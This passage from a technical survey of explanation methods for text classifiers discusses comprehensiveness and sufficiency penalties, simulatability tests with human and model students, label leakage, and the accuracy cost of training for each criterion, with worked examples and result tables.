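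This is label leakage, which Yu and colleagues call degeneration. The rationale is short and perfectly sufficient, so neither requirement reveals the problem. But the real evidence is still in the complement, and a network that reads the complement can find it.

Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, an adversary that trains to predict the correct label from the complement. The extractor minimizes

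L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

plus penalties for long or scattered rationales. L_p is the classifier's cross-entropy on rationales, L_c is the adversary's cross-entropy on complements, h is a margin and λ is a weight. If the extractor selects only "wonderful", L_p might be 0.05, and L_c might be 0.04 because the adversary can use "superbly". With h = 0.5, the maximum is 0.51. If the extractor selects both words, L_p might be 0.03, while the adversary has to guess and L_c is 0.69. The maximum is then zero.

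An extractor whose rationales are sufficient, comprehensive and compact provably minimizes this loss, provided that the other two networks are powerful enough. The proof does not show that such rationales always exist, and they do not when a text repeats its evidence more often than the length limit allows.

Yu and colleagues also tried giving the extractor the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. This helps the extractor choose relevant words but also makes leakage easier. In one degenerate case, the rationale for a scathing beer review consisted of ". looks", "no" and "no", although the review compared the beer to swamp water.

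They tested both ideas on several tasks, and on two of them compared accuracy from rationales with accuracy from complements. One task was to judge whether comments on a beer's appearance were positive, with rationales of about eight words. The other was to name the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence, such as cause and effect, with rationales of about six words. The table gives accuracy in percent. Complement accuracy comes from a network trained on the complements, even where the extractor was trained without an adversary.

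| Extractor | Beer, from rationales | Beer, from complements | Relations, from rationales | Relations, from complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the whole text | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Selects random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Lei and colleagues' method with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Knows a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
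| Knows a predicted label, with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

On the beer task, the extractor that knew a predicted label left most of the evidence outside its rationales. The rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, the same as full texts, but their complements gave 85.8%, more than the complements of random words. Training against the adversary lowered accuracy from the complements to 73.6% and accuracy from the rationales by 1.7 points. On the relation task, it lowered accuracy from the complements and raised accuracy from the rationales. The beer complements still predicted the label far better than a coin toss, which suggests that eight words were too few to hold all the evidence or that the extractor had not found the best eight.

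The adversarially trained system's complements were harder for people to classify too. Yu and colleagues hid the rationales and asked people to guess the sentiment from the remaining words. People guessed correctly 63.5% of the time with Lei and colleagues' method and 58.0% of the time with the system that combined the adversary and the predicted label. The share of texts people considered too uninformative to judge rose from 43.5% to 54.0%.

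### Penalizing the extractor or the classifier

Moving the margin inside the maximum turns Chan and colleagues' loss into max(CE(x) − CE(c) + m, 0), which differs from Yu and colleagues' penalty only in comparing the complement with the full text rather than with the rationale. The more important difference is which network is trained to reduce the loss.

In Yu and colleagues' system, the adversary learns as much as it can from "superbly", and the extractor responds by moving the word into the rationale. No network is trained to make wrong predictions from it. In Chan and colleagues' default system, this loss cannot correct the extractor, so "superbly" stays in the complement and the classifier learns to rely on it less. A new network trained on the complements would show the difference, because it could still learn to use "superbly" in Chan and colleagues' system but would not find the word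 in Yu and colleagues' complements.

The adversary's accuracy therefore indicates how much evidence a network can learn to use from the complement, which is what someone needs to know to find out what information a text contains. COMP indicates how much one particular classifier's prediction changes when the rationale is removed, so it is the score needed to explain an existing classifier.

Penalizing the extractor can still reduce accuracy. The classifier in a select-then-predict model sees only the rationale, so under a tight length limit the extractor may have to choose between the words that help the classifier most and the words whose removal most reduces the adversary's accuracy. This could explain the 1.7-point loss on the beer task.

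### Allegations before the European Court of Human Rights

In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) brought the complement penalty into a single model for legal cases. They collected 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model uses the numbered paragraphs that set out the facts to predict which of 40 articles of the human rights convention the applicants said a state had violated. Its rationales are whole paragraphs, and it is trained to select about 30% of each case.

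They tried several forms of the penalty. One used Yu and colleagues' formula. Another compared probabilities instead of cross-entropies, because a sensible margin is hard to choose when cross-entropy has no upper limit and some articles are much more common than others. A third penalized similarity between the model's internal representations of the rationale and the complement.

Chalkidis and colleagues also saw that an incomplete rationale can satisfy the criterion. If three paragraphs matter and the rationale contains two of them, it will easily beat its complement. They added a "singularity" loss, which requires the rationale to beat a random selection of paragraphs as well. The table gives averages over five runs, with F1 out of 100.

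| Training | F1, full case | F1, rationale | F1, complement | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection of paragraphs | 73.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Length control only | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 0.063 | 0.181 |
| Length control and Yu and colleagues' penalty | 72.8 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| Length control and dissimilar representations | 72.6 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
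| Length control and singularity | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

With the penalties, F1 on full cases was 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than with length control alone, which is within the variation between runs. Only the singularity loss raised COMP. With the two comprehensiveness penalties, which were meant to raise it, COMP fell from 0.181 to 0.171 and 0.156.

The way Chalkidis and colleagues combined the losses may explain part of this failure. A single model makes the predictions from both the rationale and the complement, and they wanted it to try seriously at both. So they added the complement's loss L_c to the penalty:

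max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + L_c = max(L_p + h, L_c)

Until the model reaches the margin, L_c cancels out and training improves only the predictions from rationales. Beyond the margin, training improves the predictions from complements. The sum as written therefore never rewards the model for leaving less evidence in the complement. Yu and colleagues avoid the cancellation because their adversary lowers L_c while their extractor raises it.

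Two other details may have weakened the effect. Chalkidis and colleagues gave the penalty on similar representations a weight of only 0.001, which had worked best on their development cases. Their model also mixes information across paragraphs before selecting any, so the complement probably retains information from the removed paragraphs. Even with the singularity loss, F1 from complements was 55.9, compared with 30.8 for a random classifier.

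### When sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree

Chalkidis and colleagues' singularity loss improved both scores, but the two need not move together. Suppose "superbly" alone gives "positive" a probability of 0.94, and "A wonderful film, acted" gives it 0.93. The two possible one-word rationales then score as follows:

| Rationale | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
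| "wonderful" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "superbly" | 0.04 | 0.05 |

"Wonderful" is the better rationale by sufficiency, and "superbly" is the better one by comprehensiveness. Neither score is wrong, because sufficiency depends on the classifier's output for the rationale alone, while comprehensiveness depends on its output for the text that remains when the rationale is removed.

The disagreement is larger in the artificial model that Shanklin and colleagues use for their proof. After rescaling, one rationale has a SUFF of 0.65 and a COMP of 0.75, while another has a SUFF of 0.70 and a COMP of 0.95. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversal can occur without erratic behavior.

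Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a rationale is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Faithfulness requires the intended meaning to be accurate but doesn't determine which meaning is intended. On this view, neither searching for the one correct measure nor measuring more precisely will resolve the conflicts, and whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. DeYoung and colleagues similarly wrote that the quality of rationales depends on their intended use, and they declined to favor any one score.

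Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which divide a score among factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

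The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Applying the two deletion criteria to the same numbers, with log-odds in place of probabilities, gives a split verdict:

| Reasons in the notice | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and heavy credit use | 6.5 | 7.0 |

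One purpose of the notices is to help people improve their applications and correct errors. If the record of heavy credit use is wrong, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other entry except the credit history. Only the second notice would prompt the applicant to check that record, which is a reason to prefer comprehensiveness in this setting.

It is not decisive, because redundancy causes trouble here as well. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. A test that corrects factors one at a time therefore attributes none of the penalty to either. The regulations don't settle the choice either, since they require accurate reasons but don't specify how to select them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that defenders of the Shapley ranking must explain why dividing joint effects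 should decide which reasons the applicant sees.

Their framework covers only the evaluation of a fixed model. In training, the choice of criterion also affects the classifier. A comprehensiveness loss can train it to ignore evidence outside the rationale, while a sufficiency loss trains it to predict without that evidence. A lender that trained its model with a comprehensiveness loss could end up judging applicants differently in order to improve its notices' scores.

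## Simulatability: predicting what the classifier will say

Both deletion scores come from running the classifier on shortened texts. Simulatability leaves the texts intact and measures how well an observer can predict the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones. If an observer who has seen rationales for some reviews can predict the answers to new reviews better than one who hasn't, the rationales have conveyed something about how the classifier works.

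### People as observers

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed testing explanations by forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the classifier's output. Taken literally, this task is often too easy. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability along with its importance scores, and that probability reveals the output.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave explanations only for practice examples. They had 32 undergraduates study 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predict its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The students then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs between ones the classifier got right and ones it got wrong, so nobody could do well just by giving the correct label. They also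 ran a counterfactual version, in which people saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

On excerpts from film reviews, people correctly predicted 62.7% of the classifier's outputs before they saw explanations. Averaged over both tasks, five kinds of explanation changed this accuracy by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points. The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. LIME produced the only clear gain for a single method in either type of data, improving predictions on tables of personal data by 11.3 points. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them.

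### A model as the student

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced the person with a model, which can study thousands of examples. The classifier acts as a teacher and labels a set of texts. One student trains on the texts and these labels, while another also receives the classifier's rationales. Both students then label new texts without any rationales. Their score is

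simulation accuracy = share of new texts that student and classifier label the same

and the value of the rationales is the second student's score minus the first's. Withholding rationales at the end is essential, because otherwise the student could read the answer off the rationale.

Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of learning from a rationale. One adds a loss that pushes the student's attention toward the selected tokens. The other gives the student a second task, predicting which tokens the rationale contains.

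The test must also limit the form of the explanations and the amount of training data. If an explanation could take any form, it could consist of all the classifier's weights, which the student could copy to score 100% even though no person could understand them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and include students whose architecture differs from the classifier's. A capable student can also learn the classifier's behavior without explanations if it trains on enough of the classifier's answers. In their question-answering experiments, explanations raised the student's F1 by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000.

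The table shows results for a BERT classifier that labeled 93.5% of film reviews correctly. The student was another BERT, trained on 1,000 reviews with the attention loss, and each rationale contained the top 10% of tokens.

| Rationale given to the student | Simulation accuracy (%) | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | – | – |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
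| LIME | 91.3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

LIME had the best deletion scores but did not help the student. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, which resemble the texts in deletion tests. Attention rationales helped most, and only their gain was marked as statistically significant in the table. The attention loss may favor them, but they also ranked near the top for a student network without an attention mechanism.

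The ranking from the automated test did not hold for people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with rationales and asked them to predict the classifier's answers for 20 new ones. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random tokens, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the automated test is not meant to reproduce the conditions of a human study.

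### Training an extractor to teach

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a training method. Their extractor combines the attention scores from the classifier's 48 attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms running in parallel. Each head has an adjustable weight, and training looks for the weights that produce the most instructive rationales. The problem has two levels, because the quality of an extractor depends on what a student learns from it. Each round of training has three steps:

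1. The student takes one training step to reduce L_sim + β · L_expl. L_sim is its cross-entropy against the classifier's answers, L_expl measures how far its own explanations are from the classifier's, and β sets how much the explanations count.
2. The student takes a second, provisional step on the same loss. The method uses the result only for step 3 and then discards it.
3. The provisional student labels held-out texts without explanations. The extractor then adjusts its head weights in the direction that would have brought these labels closer to the classifier's.

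The last step works because the head weights influence the student's weights through L_expl. If θ stands for the student's weights, φ for the head weights and η for the size of the provisional step, the chain rule gives

∂L_sim/∂φ = −ηβ · (∂L_sim/∂θ) · (∂²L_expl/∂θ∂φ)

with L_sim measured on the held-out texts. A head therefore gains weight if imitating it would have moved the student toward the classifier's answers. If β is zero, the student ignores explanations and the derivative vanishes. An exact solution would train a student to completion before every change to the extractor, which would take far too much computation.

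On film reviews, a student with 500 training examples and no explanations agreed with the classifier on 81.7% of new texts. Explanations from the best of five fixed extractors raised this to 84.8%, and those from the trained extractor raised it to 91.5%. With 2,000 examples, agreement was 84.8% without explanations, 91.5% with the best fixed extractor and 92.8% with the trained one. The trained extractor's rationales also matched the words people had marked better than the fixed extractors' rationales did. None of this could affect the classifier's accuracy, since only the student and the extractors changed.

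### Agreement that needs no explanation

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate and a student is 90% accurate. The classifier is wrong on 5% of texts and the student on 10%. Even if they never make a mistake on the same text, they can disagree on at most 15%, so they must agree on at least 85%. In general,

agreement ≥ classifier's accuracy + student's accuracy − 1

The student and the classifier can agree on at most 95% of texts, because on at least 5% of texts the student is wrong and the classifier is right. If there were two classes and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 86%.

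If the classifier were only 80% accurate, the guaranteed agreement with the same student would fall from 85% to 70%. Simulation accuracy thus tends to rise with the classifier's accuracy even when the explanations are useless, so the test has to subtract a baseline measured without explanations. A high baseline leaves little room for improvement. In the table above, the student without rationales agreed with the classifier on 91.5% of reviews, so the largest possible gain was 8.5 points.

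Subtracting the baseline also gives the right result for the constant classifier, which labels every review positive. A student learns this from only a few examples and then simulates the classifier with 100% accuracy, even without explanations. The gain from explanations is therefore zero.

Cross-entropy penalizes every error, whereas simulatability penalizes only unpredictable behavior. For example, a "keyword" classifier might be 90% accurate and err only by treating "wonderful" as decisive, as in the negative review "A wonderful film, if you need help falling asleep". An "erratic" classifier might also be 90% accurate, but make errors that follow no pattern the student can learn. The two could have the same cross-entropy, and an observer who knows only the correct labels would agree with either one on 90% of texts. Rationales that reveal the role of "wonderful" could raise agreement with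 the keyword classifier to 100%, but no rationale would help with the erratic one.

Some researchers score the observer's predictions against the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, did so because the noise they added to their models often left outputs too degraded to simulate. This version measures whether an explanation helps the observer do the task. It would penalize an accurate account of the keyword classifier, since an observer who followed that account would repeat the classifier's mistakes.

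The difference matters most when researchers train the classifier itself for simulatability, as Xie and colleagues did. In a simple version, the classifier's loss has an extra term, with weight a, for departing from the student's probabilities. If both terms are cross-entropies, their sum is lowest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of

(1 + a · q) / (1 + a)

where q is the probability that the student gives to that label. If q is 0.95 and a is 0.5, the target is 0.98, and the extra term hardly matters. If the student is wrong and q is 0.10, the target falls to 0.70. With a weight of 2, it falls to 0.40, and the classifier would do best to give the wrong answer too. Simulatability therefore agrees with cross-entropy on texts that the student gets right and opposes it on texts where the classifier knows better. Rationales that teach the student to handle those texts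 would reduce the conflict.

### When the explanation contains the answer

Some tests give the observer the explanation of the prediction it has to guess, so label leakage can raise the score. Training for simulatability can also cause leakage. Fernandes and colleagues report that an earlier extractor trained this way sometimes selected only punctuation or common words such as "the" to signal the label.

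Pruthi and colleagues tried a simple code in their test, selecting the first 10% of tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. The code was useless because the student had no rationales when it was tested, and in the setting of the table above it lowered simulation accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%. The test protected less clearly against the code when the student was a small recurrent network that learned to predict the rationales as a second task. With 4,000 examples, this network's simulation accuracy was 71.1% without rationales, 75.8% with random tokens and 77.4% with the code. Pruthi and colleagues did not mark either gain as significant, but the gains are a reason to compare rationales with random and trivial ones as well as with none.

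Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for leakage while still showing explanations to the observer. Their evidence concerns explanations written in sentences, not selected tokens. A model plays the observer and makes three predictions of each answer: from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the example counts as leaking. The explanation's effect is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction from the input into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score is

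LAS = ½ · (average effect on leaking examples + average effect on other examples)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve predictions by 10 points on average, while the other 10 make predictions worse by 20 points. The plain average is a gain of 7 points, but LAS is −5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Adjusting for leakage can reverse the conclusion about a system's explanations. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task behind e-SNLI, the observer predicted 93.7% of one system's answers correctly when it saw both inputs and explanations. But the system's LAS was −15.8, mainly because the explanations that did not leak tended to lower the observer's accuracy. Explanations written by people had a LAS of 4.3.

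Pruthi and colleagues object that the score becomes unreliable or undefined when nearly all or all explanations leak. If every explanation leaks, the second average has no examples and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, the remaining example determines half the score. This worry is realistic because Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak.

The method also has a problem with selected tokens, because it counts a rationale as leaking even when the rationale conveys the answer through its meaning. For example, anyone who reads only "wonderful" can guess that the classifier's answer was "positive". Any rationale that is sufficient for the observer would count as leaking. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage bad in itself, so they group examples by leakage instead of discarding the leaking ones.

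They also trained models to produce explanations that help the observer, with a penalty if the explanation alone makes the answer predictable. The penalty conflicts with sufficiency, which may be acceptable for written explanations, but for token rationales it would directly oppose a sufficiency loss. The approach raised LAS significantly in only one of four comparisons that used ordinary gradient training, and accuracy did not change significantly.

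### Questions without correct answers

Withholding explanations at test time prevents this kind of leakage, but explanations can still help for the wrong reason. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers calculus questions. If the model is usually right, an "explanation" that only teaches calculus would help an observer predict its answers, even though it contains nothing about the model.

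Their benchmark therefore uses yes-or-no questions with no objective answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Accuracy is undefined for these questions, so the observer cannot match the model simply because both are right. Each question comes from a template with five blanks. Some of the phrases used to fill them appear only in the test questions, so the observer must apply what it has learned to new situations.

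Mills and colleagues tested whether explanations of two language models' answers helped a larger model, GPT-4, predict how they would answer new questions. The explanations were attention scores, integrated gradients, written explanations and contrasting examples. For each test question, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the model's answers and their explanations, but no explanation for the test question itself. It then predicted how likely the model was to answer "yes". Averaged over the benchmark's twelve topics, none of these methods improved predictions over the same questions and answers without explanations.

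A weak observer could have caused this result, so Mills and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true. Its predictions improved, which shows that it could use a good explanation.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Most classification tasks have correct answers, and a language model can often do the task before the test begins. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined how this affects the scores. They used classifiers for six datasets, including film reviews, news topics and emotions, and four language models as simulators. In each trial, a simulator could study 20 texts with the classifier's answers and then had to predict its answers for 20 others. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong. Explanations accompanied only the study material and were word importance scores, written explanations or descriptions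 of concepts inside the classifier.

In one baseline, the simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, yet they still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must repeat at least 40% of the classifier's errors. This may happen because the same texts mislead both models, or because some of the dataset's labels are wrong.

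Long film reviews from IMDb showed the opposite pattern. Given only the class names, every simulator gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half the reviews. The simulators were doing their own classification instead of imitating the classifier.

Explanations changed the simulators' scores little. For three of the four simulators, concept descriptions generally raised the average score by one to three points. Word importance scores produced a significant gain for only one simulator, and written explanations produced none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on average with every kind of explanation. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told a simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, its scores generally fell.

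These small gains could mean that the explanations contained little information or that the simulators made little use of it. One comparison suggests that the simulators made little use of it. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another method associated that class only with the absence of academic words such as "Professor". Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712.

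An earlier version of the test replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to keep simulators from relying on what they already knew. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new way for information to leak. They invented an explanation that only gives the class name behind each label, such as "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored 0.022 higher than the best genuine concept method and 0.138 higher than the baseline without explanations.

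They recommend including such a leakage baseline, testing more of the texts the classifier gets wrong, and running several simulators enough times to get stable results. They also recommend new or difficult tasks, since explanations helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models may behave differently.

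Another control is to give the observer an explanation from a different model. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* for models that answer questions about a passage. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most important token changed the share of exact matches by −1.1 to +0.6 points, while quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17. The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from the reasoning a model wrote before answering.

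For Llama-3, that reasoning improved predictions of the model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model. A baseline without explanations cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of knowing more about the model, which the explanation is supposed to describe.

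## The accuracy cost measured for each criterion

If the algebra holds in practice, training for sufficiency should reduce accuracy only a little and training for comprehensiveness should reduce it more, while the effect of training for simulatability should depend on how well the student does the task. These predictions can be checked against Xie and colleagues' results with IvRA, a system that trains the same classifier for different criteria. Xie and colleagues also trained for consistency, which reduced accuracy far more than the other three criteria did.

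### Explanations from trainable attention

IvRA takes its explanations from attention. Each attention head in a classifier like BERT gives every token a query vector and a key vector, and compares queries with keys to set how much each token draws on the others. A common way to get one importance score per token is to average over heads and layers. IvRA replaces the plain average with trainable weights for the components of the query and key vectors, the heads, and the layers, then normalizes the scores to add up to 1. The extractor that Fernandes and colleagues trained had weights only for the heads. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the component weights reduced the explanation losses the most and the layer weights the least.

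Every IvRA model trains on cross-entropy plus the loss for at least one criterion. The two deletion losses have the same form as Chan and colleagues', but use the predicted label instead of the correct one. The simulatability loss combines the student's errors in predicting the classifier's answers with the distance between the student's attention and the classifier's. It uses the same two-level training as Fernandes and colleagues.

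### Consistency and its loss

Consistency is a property of pairs of texts. For each pair, Xie and colleagues measure how far apart the classifier's internal representations of the two texts are, averaged over its layers, and how far apart the two explanations are. The consistency score is

CONS = Spearman correlation between representation distances and explanation distances

A Spearman correlation compares rankings. Suppose the classifier represents reviews A and B as the most similar pair, then A and C, then B and C. If the similarity of their explanations follows the same order, the score is 1. If the last two pairs swap places, the score is 0.5. The score does not depend on whether the selected tokens influenced the prediction, so consistent explanations can still be unfaithful.

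The training loss for a pair of texts i and j is

L_cons = KL(r_i, r_j) / (d_ij + ε)

where r_i and r_j are the lists of token scores, KL measures how different they are, d_ij is the distance between the representations, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Similar texts have a small d_ij, so differences between their explanations count for more.

This loss rewards only half of what the score measures. A high score requires different explanations for different texts, but the loss is lowest when every text has the same explanation. If every explanation assigns equal importance to all tokens, the loss for any two texts of the same length is zero, even though the explanations carry no information.

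The formula also compares token scores position by position. For example, the explanations for "A wonderful film, superbly acted" and "Superbly acted, a wonderful film" might both give "wonderful" and "superbly" 0.4 each and the other four tokens, including the comma, 0.05 each. The explanations select the same words, but KL is 0.73 because "wonderful" and "superbly" are the second and fifth tokens in the first review and the fifth and first in the second. KL would be zero if both explanations gave 0.4 to the second and fifth tokens, which are "acted" and "wonderful" in the second review. A classifier that has to attend to fixed positions will miss evidence that appears elsewhere, which could explain much of the lost accuracy, although Xie and colleagues did not test this.

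### Accuracy with each combination of losses

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy with ELECTRA, a pretrained network similar to BERT, on IMDb (long film reviews), SNLI (sentence pairs), and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from ordinary training in parentheses.

| Criteria in the training loss | IMDb | SNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
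| None (cross-entropy only) | 95.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Sufficiency | 95.2 (−0.2) | 90.3 (−0.9) | 89.4 (−0.5) |
| Simulatability | 95.0 (−0.4) | 89.8 (−1.4) | 89.0 (−0.9) |
| Comprehensiveness | 93.1 (−2.3) | 87.5 (−3.7) | 88.0 (−1.9) |
| Consistency | 87.6 (−7.8) | 84.7 (−6.5) | 79.5 (−10.4) |
| Simulatability, sufficiency | 95.2 (−0.2) | 90.0 (−1.2) | 89.2 (−0.7) |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 94.3 (−1.1) | 88.4 (−2.8) | 88.8 (−1.1) |
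| Simulatability, comprehensiveness | 93.6 (−1.8) | 88.7 (−2.5) | 88.7 (−1.2) |
| Sufficiency, consistency | 91.1 (−4.3) | 87.7 (−3.5) | 82.8 (−7.1) |
| Simulatability, consistency | 90.0 (−5.4) | 86.8 (−4.4) | 81.2 (−8.7) |
| Comprehensiveness, consistency | 88.8 (−6.6) | 85.9 (−5.3) | 82.0 (−7.9) |
| All four | 91.8 (−3.6) | 88.5 (−2.7) | 83.1 (−6.8) |

The four criteria rank in the same order on all three datasets. On SQuAD, consistency training raised the share of wrong answers from 10.1% to 20.5%.

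The smallest differences may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues report the spread over five runs for their explanation scores but not for accuracy. IMDb has 25,000 test reviews, so the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 95% is about 0.2 points if the errors are independent, not counting variation between training runs. The accuracy drop from sufficiency on IMDb is no larger than that. The drops from comprehensiveness and consistency are at least ten times as large.

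Training for all four criteria at once lowered accuracy on IMDb by only 3.6 points, although the losses from training for each one separately total 10.7. On every dataset, training for consistency and any other criterion together lowered accuracy less than training for consistency alone. One reason is that every combination produced worse explanations, meeting each of its criteria less well than a model trained for that criterion alone. Consistency interfered most with the other criteria, while simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible pair.

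The gains in explanation quality also varied widely between criteria. On IMDb, compared with averaged attention, the best version of IvRA improved SUFF from 0.157 to 0.040 and COMP from 0.115 to 0.323. Consistency rose only from 0.302 to 0.378, and LIME, a post hoc method that leaves accuracy unchanged, scored 0.338 on the same measure.

### Brevity or training pressure?

Xie and colleagues suggest that sufficiency and simulatability reduce accuracy only slightly because both emphasize selecting only a few important words more than comprehensiveness does, and this also helps classification. Consistency requires similar selections in similar texts, which has no direct connection to the correct label.

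They offer this as a hypothesis, and some of their results support it. The version of IvRA that can set token weights to exactly zero, which had the lower COMP, did better on simulatability and sufficiency. It also selected fewer important tokens when trained for sufficiency than when trained for comprehensiveness. The version that gives every token some weight selected about the same number in both cases, so brevity could not explain a difference in accuracy there. The sparsity of the explanations was itself a result of the training, so testing the hypothesis would require setting the length of the rationales directly, varying it, and measuring whether accuracy changes with it.

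Kamp and colleagues found that more sufficient human rationales did not reliably improve classifiers. This weakens the general idea that compact, sufficient evidence makes good training material, but the evidence is only indirect because their training method was different.

A simpler possible explanation is that the losses differed in strength. Xie and colleagues tried margins from 0.1 to 1 and report explanation scores with a margin of 1 for comprehensiveness and 0.1 for sufficiency. In the running example, a margin of 0.1 stops the comprehensiveness loss once the probability on the complement has fallen to 0.89. With a margin of 1, the loss continues until the probability is 0.36, which in a two-class task means the classifier prefers the opposite label.

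The two losses also behave differently as training succeeds. The cross-entropy of a class changes with its log-odds at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the class. Sufficiency training raises p on the rationale, so its gradient weakens, from 0.05 at p = 0.95 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Comprehensiveness training lowers p on the complement, so its gradient strengthens, from 0.04 at p = 0.96 to 0.64 at p = 0.36, and only the margin stops the training from lowering p further. A margin of 1 may therefore account for part of the gap between the two criteria, and repeating the comparison with a margin of 0.1 for both would show how much.

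The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also affect accuracy. In a search over training settings on IMDb with a larger model, Llama-2, simulatability training worked best with small steps, while consistency training worked best with larger initial steps that shrank quickly. Large steps can damage what a pretrained model has learned. If each model in the accuracy comparison used the settings that suited its criterion, some of the accuracy lost under consistency training may have been due to the learning rate.

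### Consistency training that did not reduce accuracy

An earlier experiment had the opposite result for a different kind of consistency. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, 2021) trained BERT to predict a label and to select the sentences that support it, using human rationales as examples. To train for consistency, they masked random words in each text and penalized changes in the sentence scores.

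Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.7% on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), from 71.4% to 72.2% on MultiRC, and from 87.4% to 90.0% on film reviews. The explanations became more stable on all three datasets. On MultiRC, the average difference between a text's sentence scores and those of its masked copy fell from 7.83 to 3.01.

The masked copy nearly always has the same correct label as the original and the same supporting sentences in the same places, so it is reasonable to compare their scores position by position. The penalty trains the classifier not to depend on incidental words. IvRA's loss compares different texts, whose evidence may be in different places. The large drop in accuracy in IvRA's results is therefore due to that loss, and other definitions of consistency need not cause it.

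An ordinary BERT without explanations scored 90.1% on the film reviews, so consistency training only recovered the accuracy that the explanation model had lost. The film-review test set has about 200 texts, so 2.6 points is about five texts. On MultiRC, the explanation model was more accurate than ordinary BERT's 67.7% even before consistency training.

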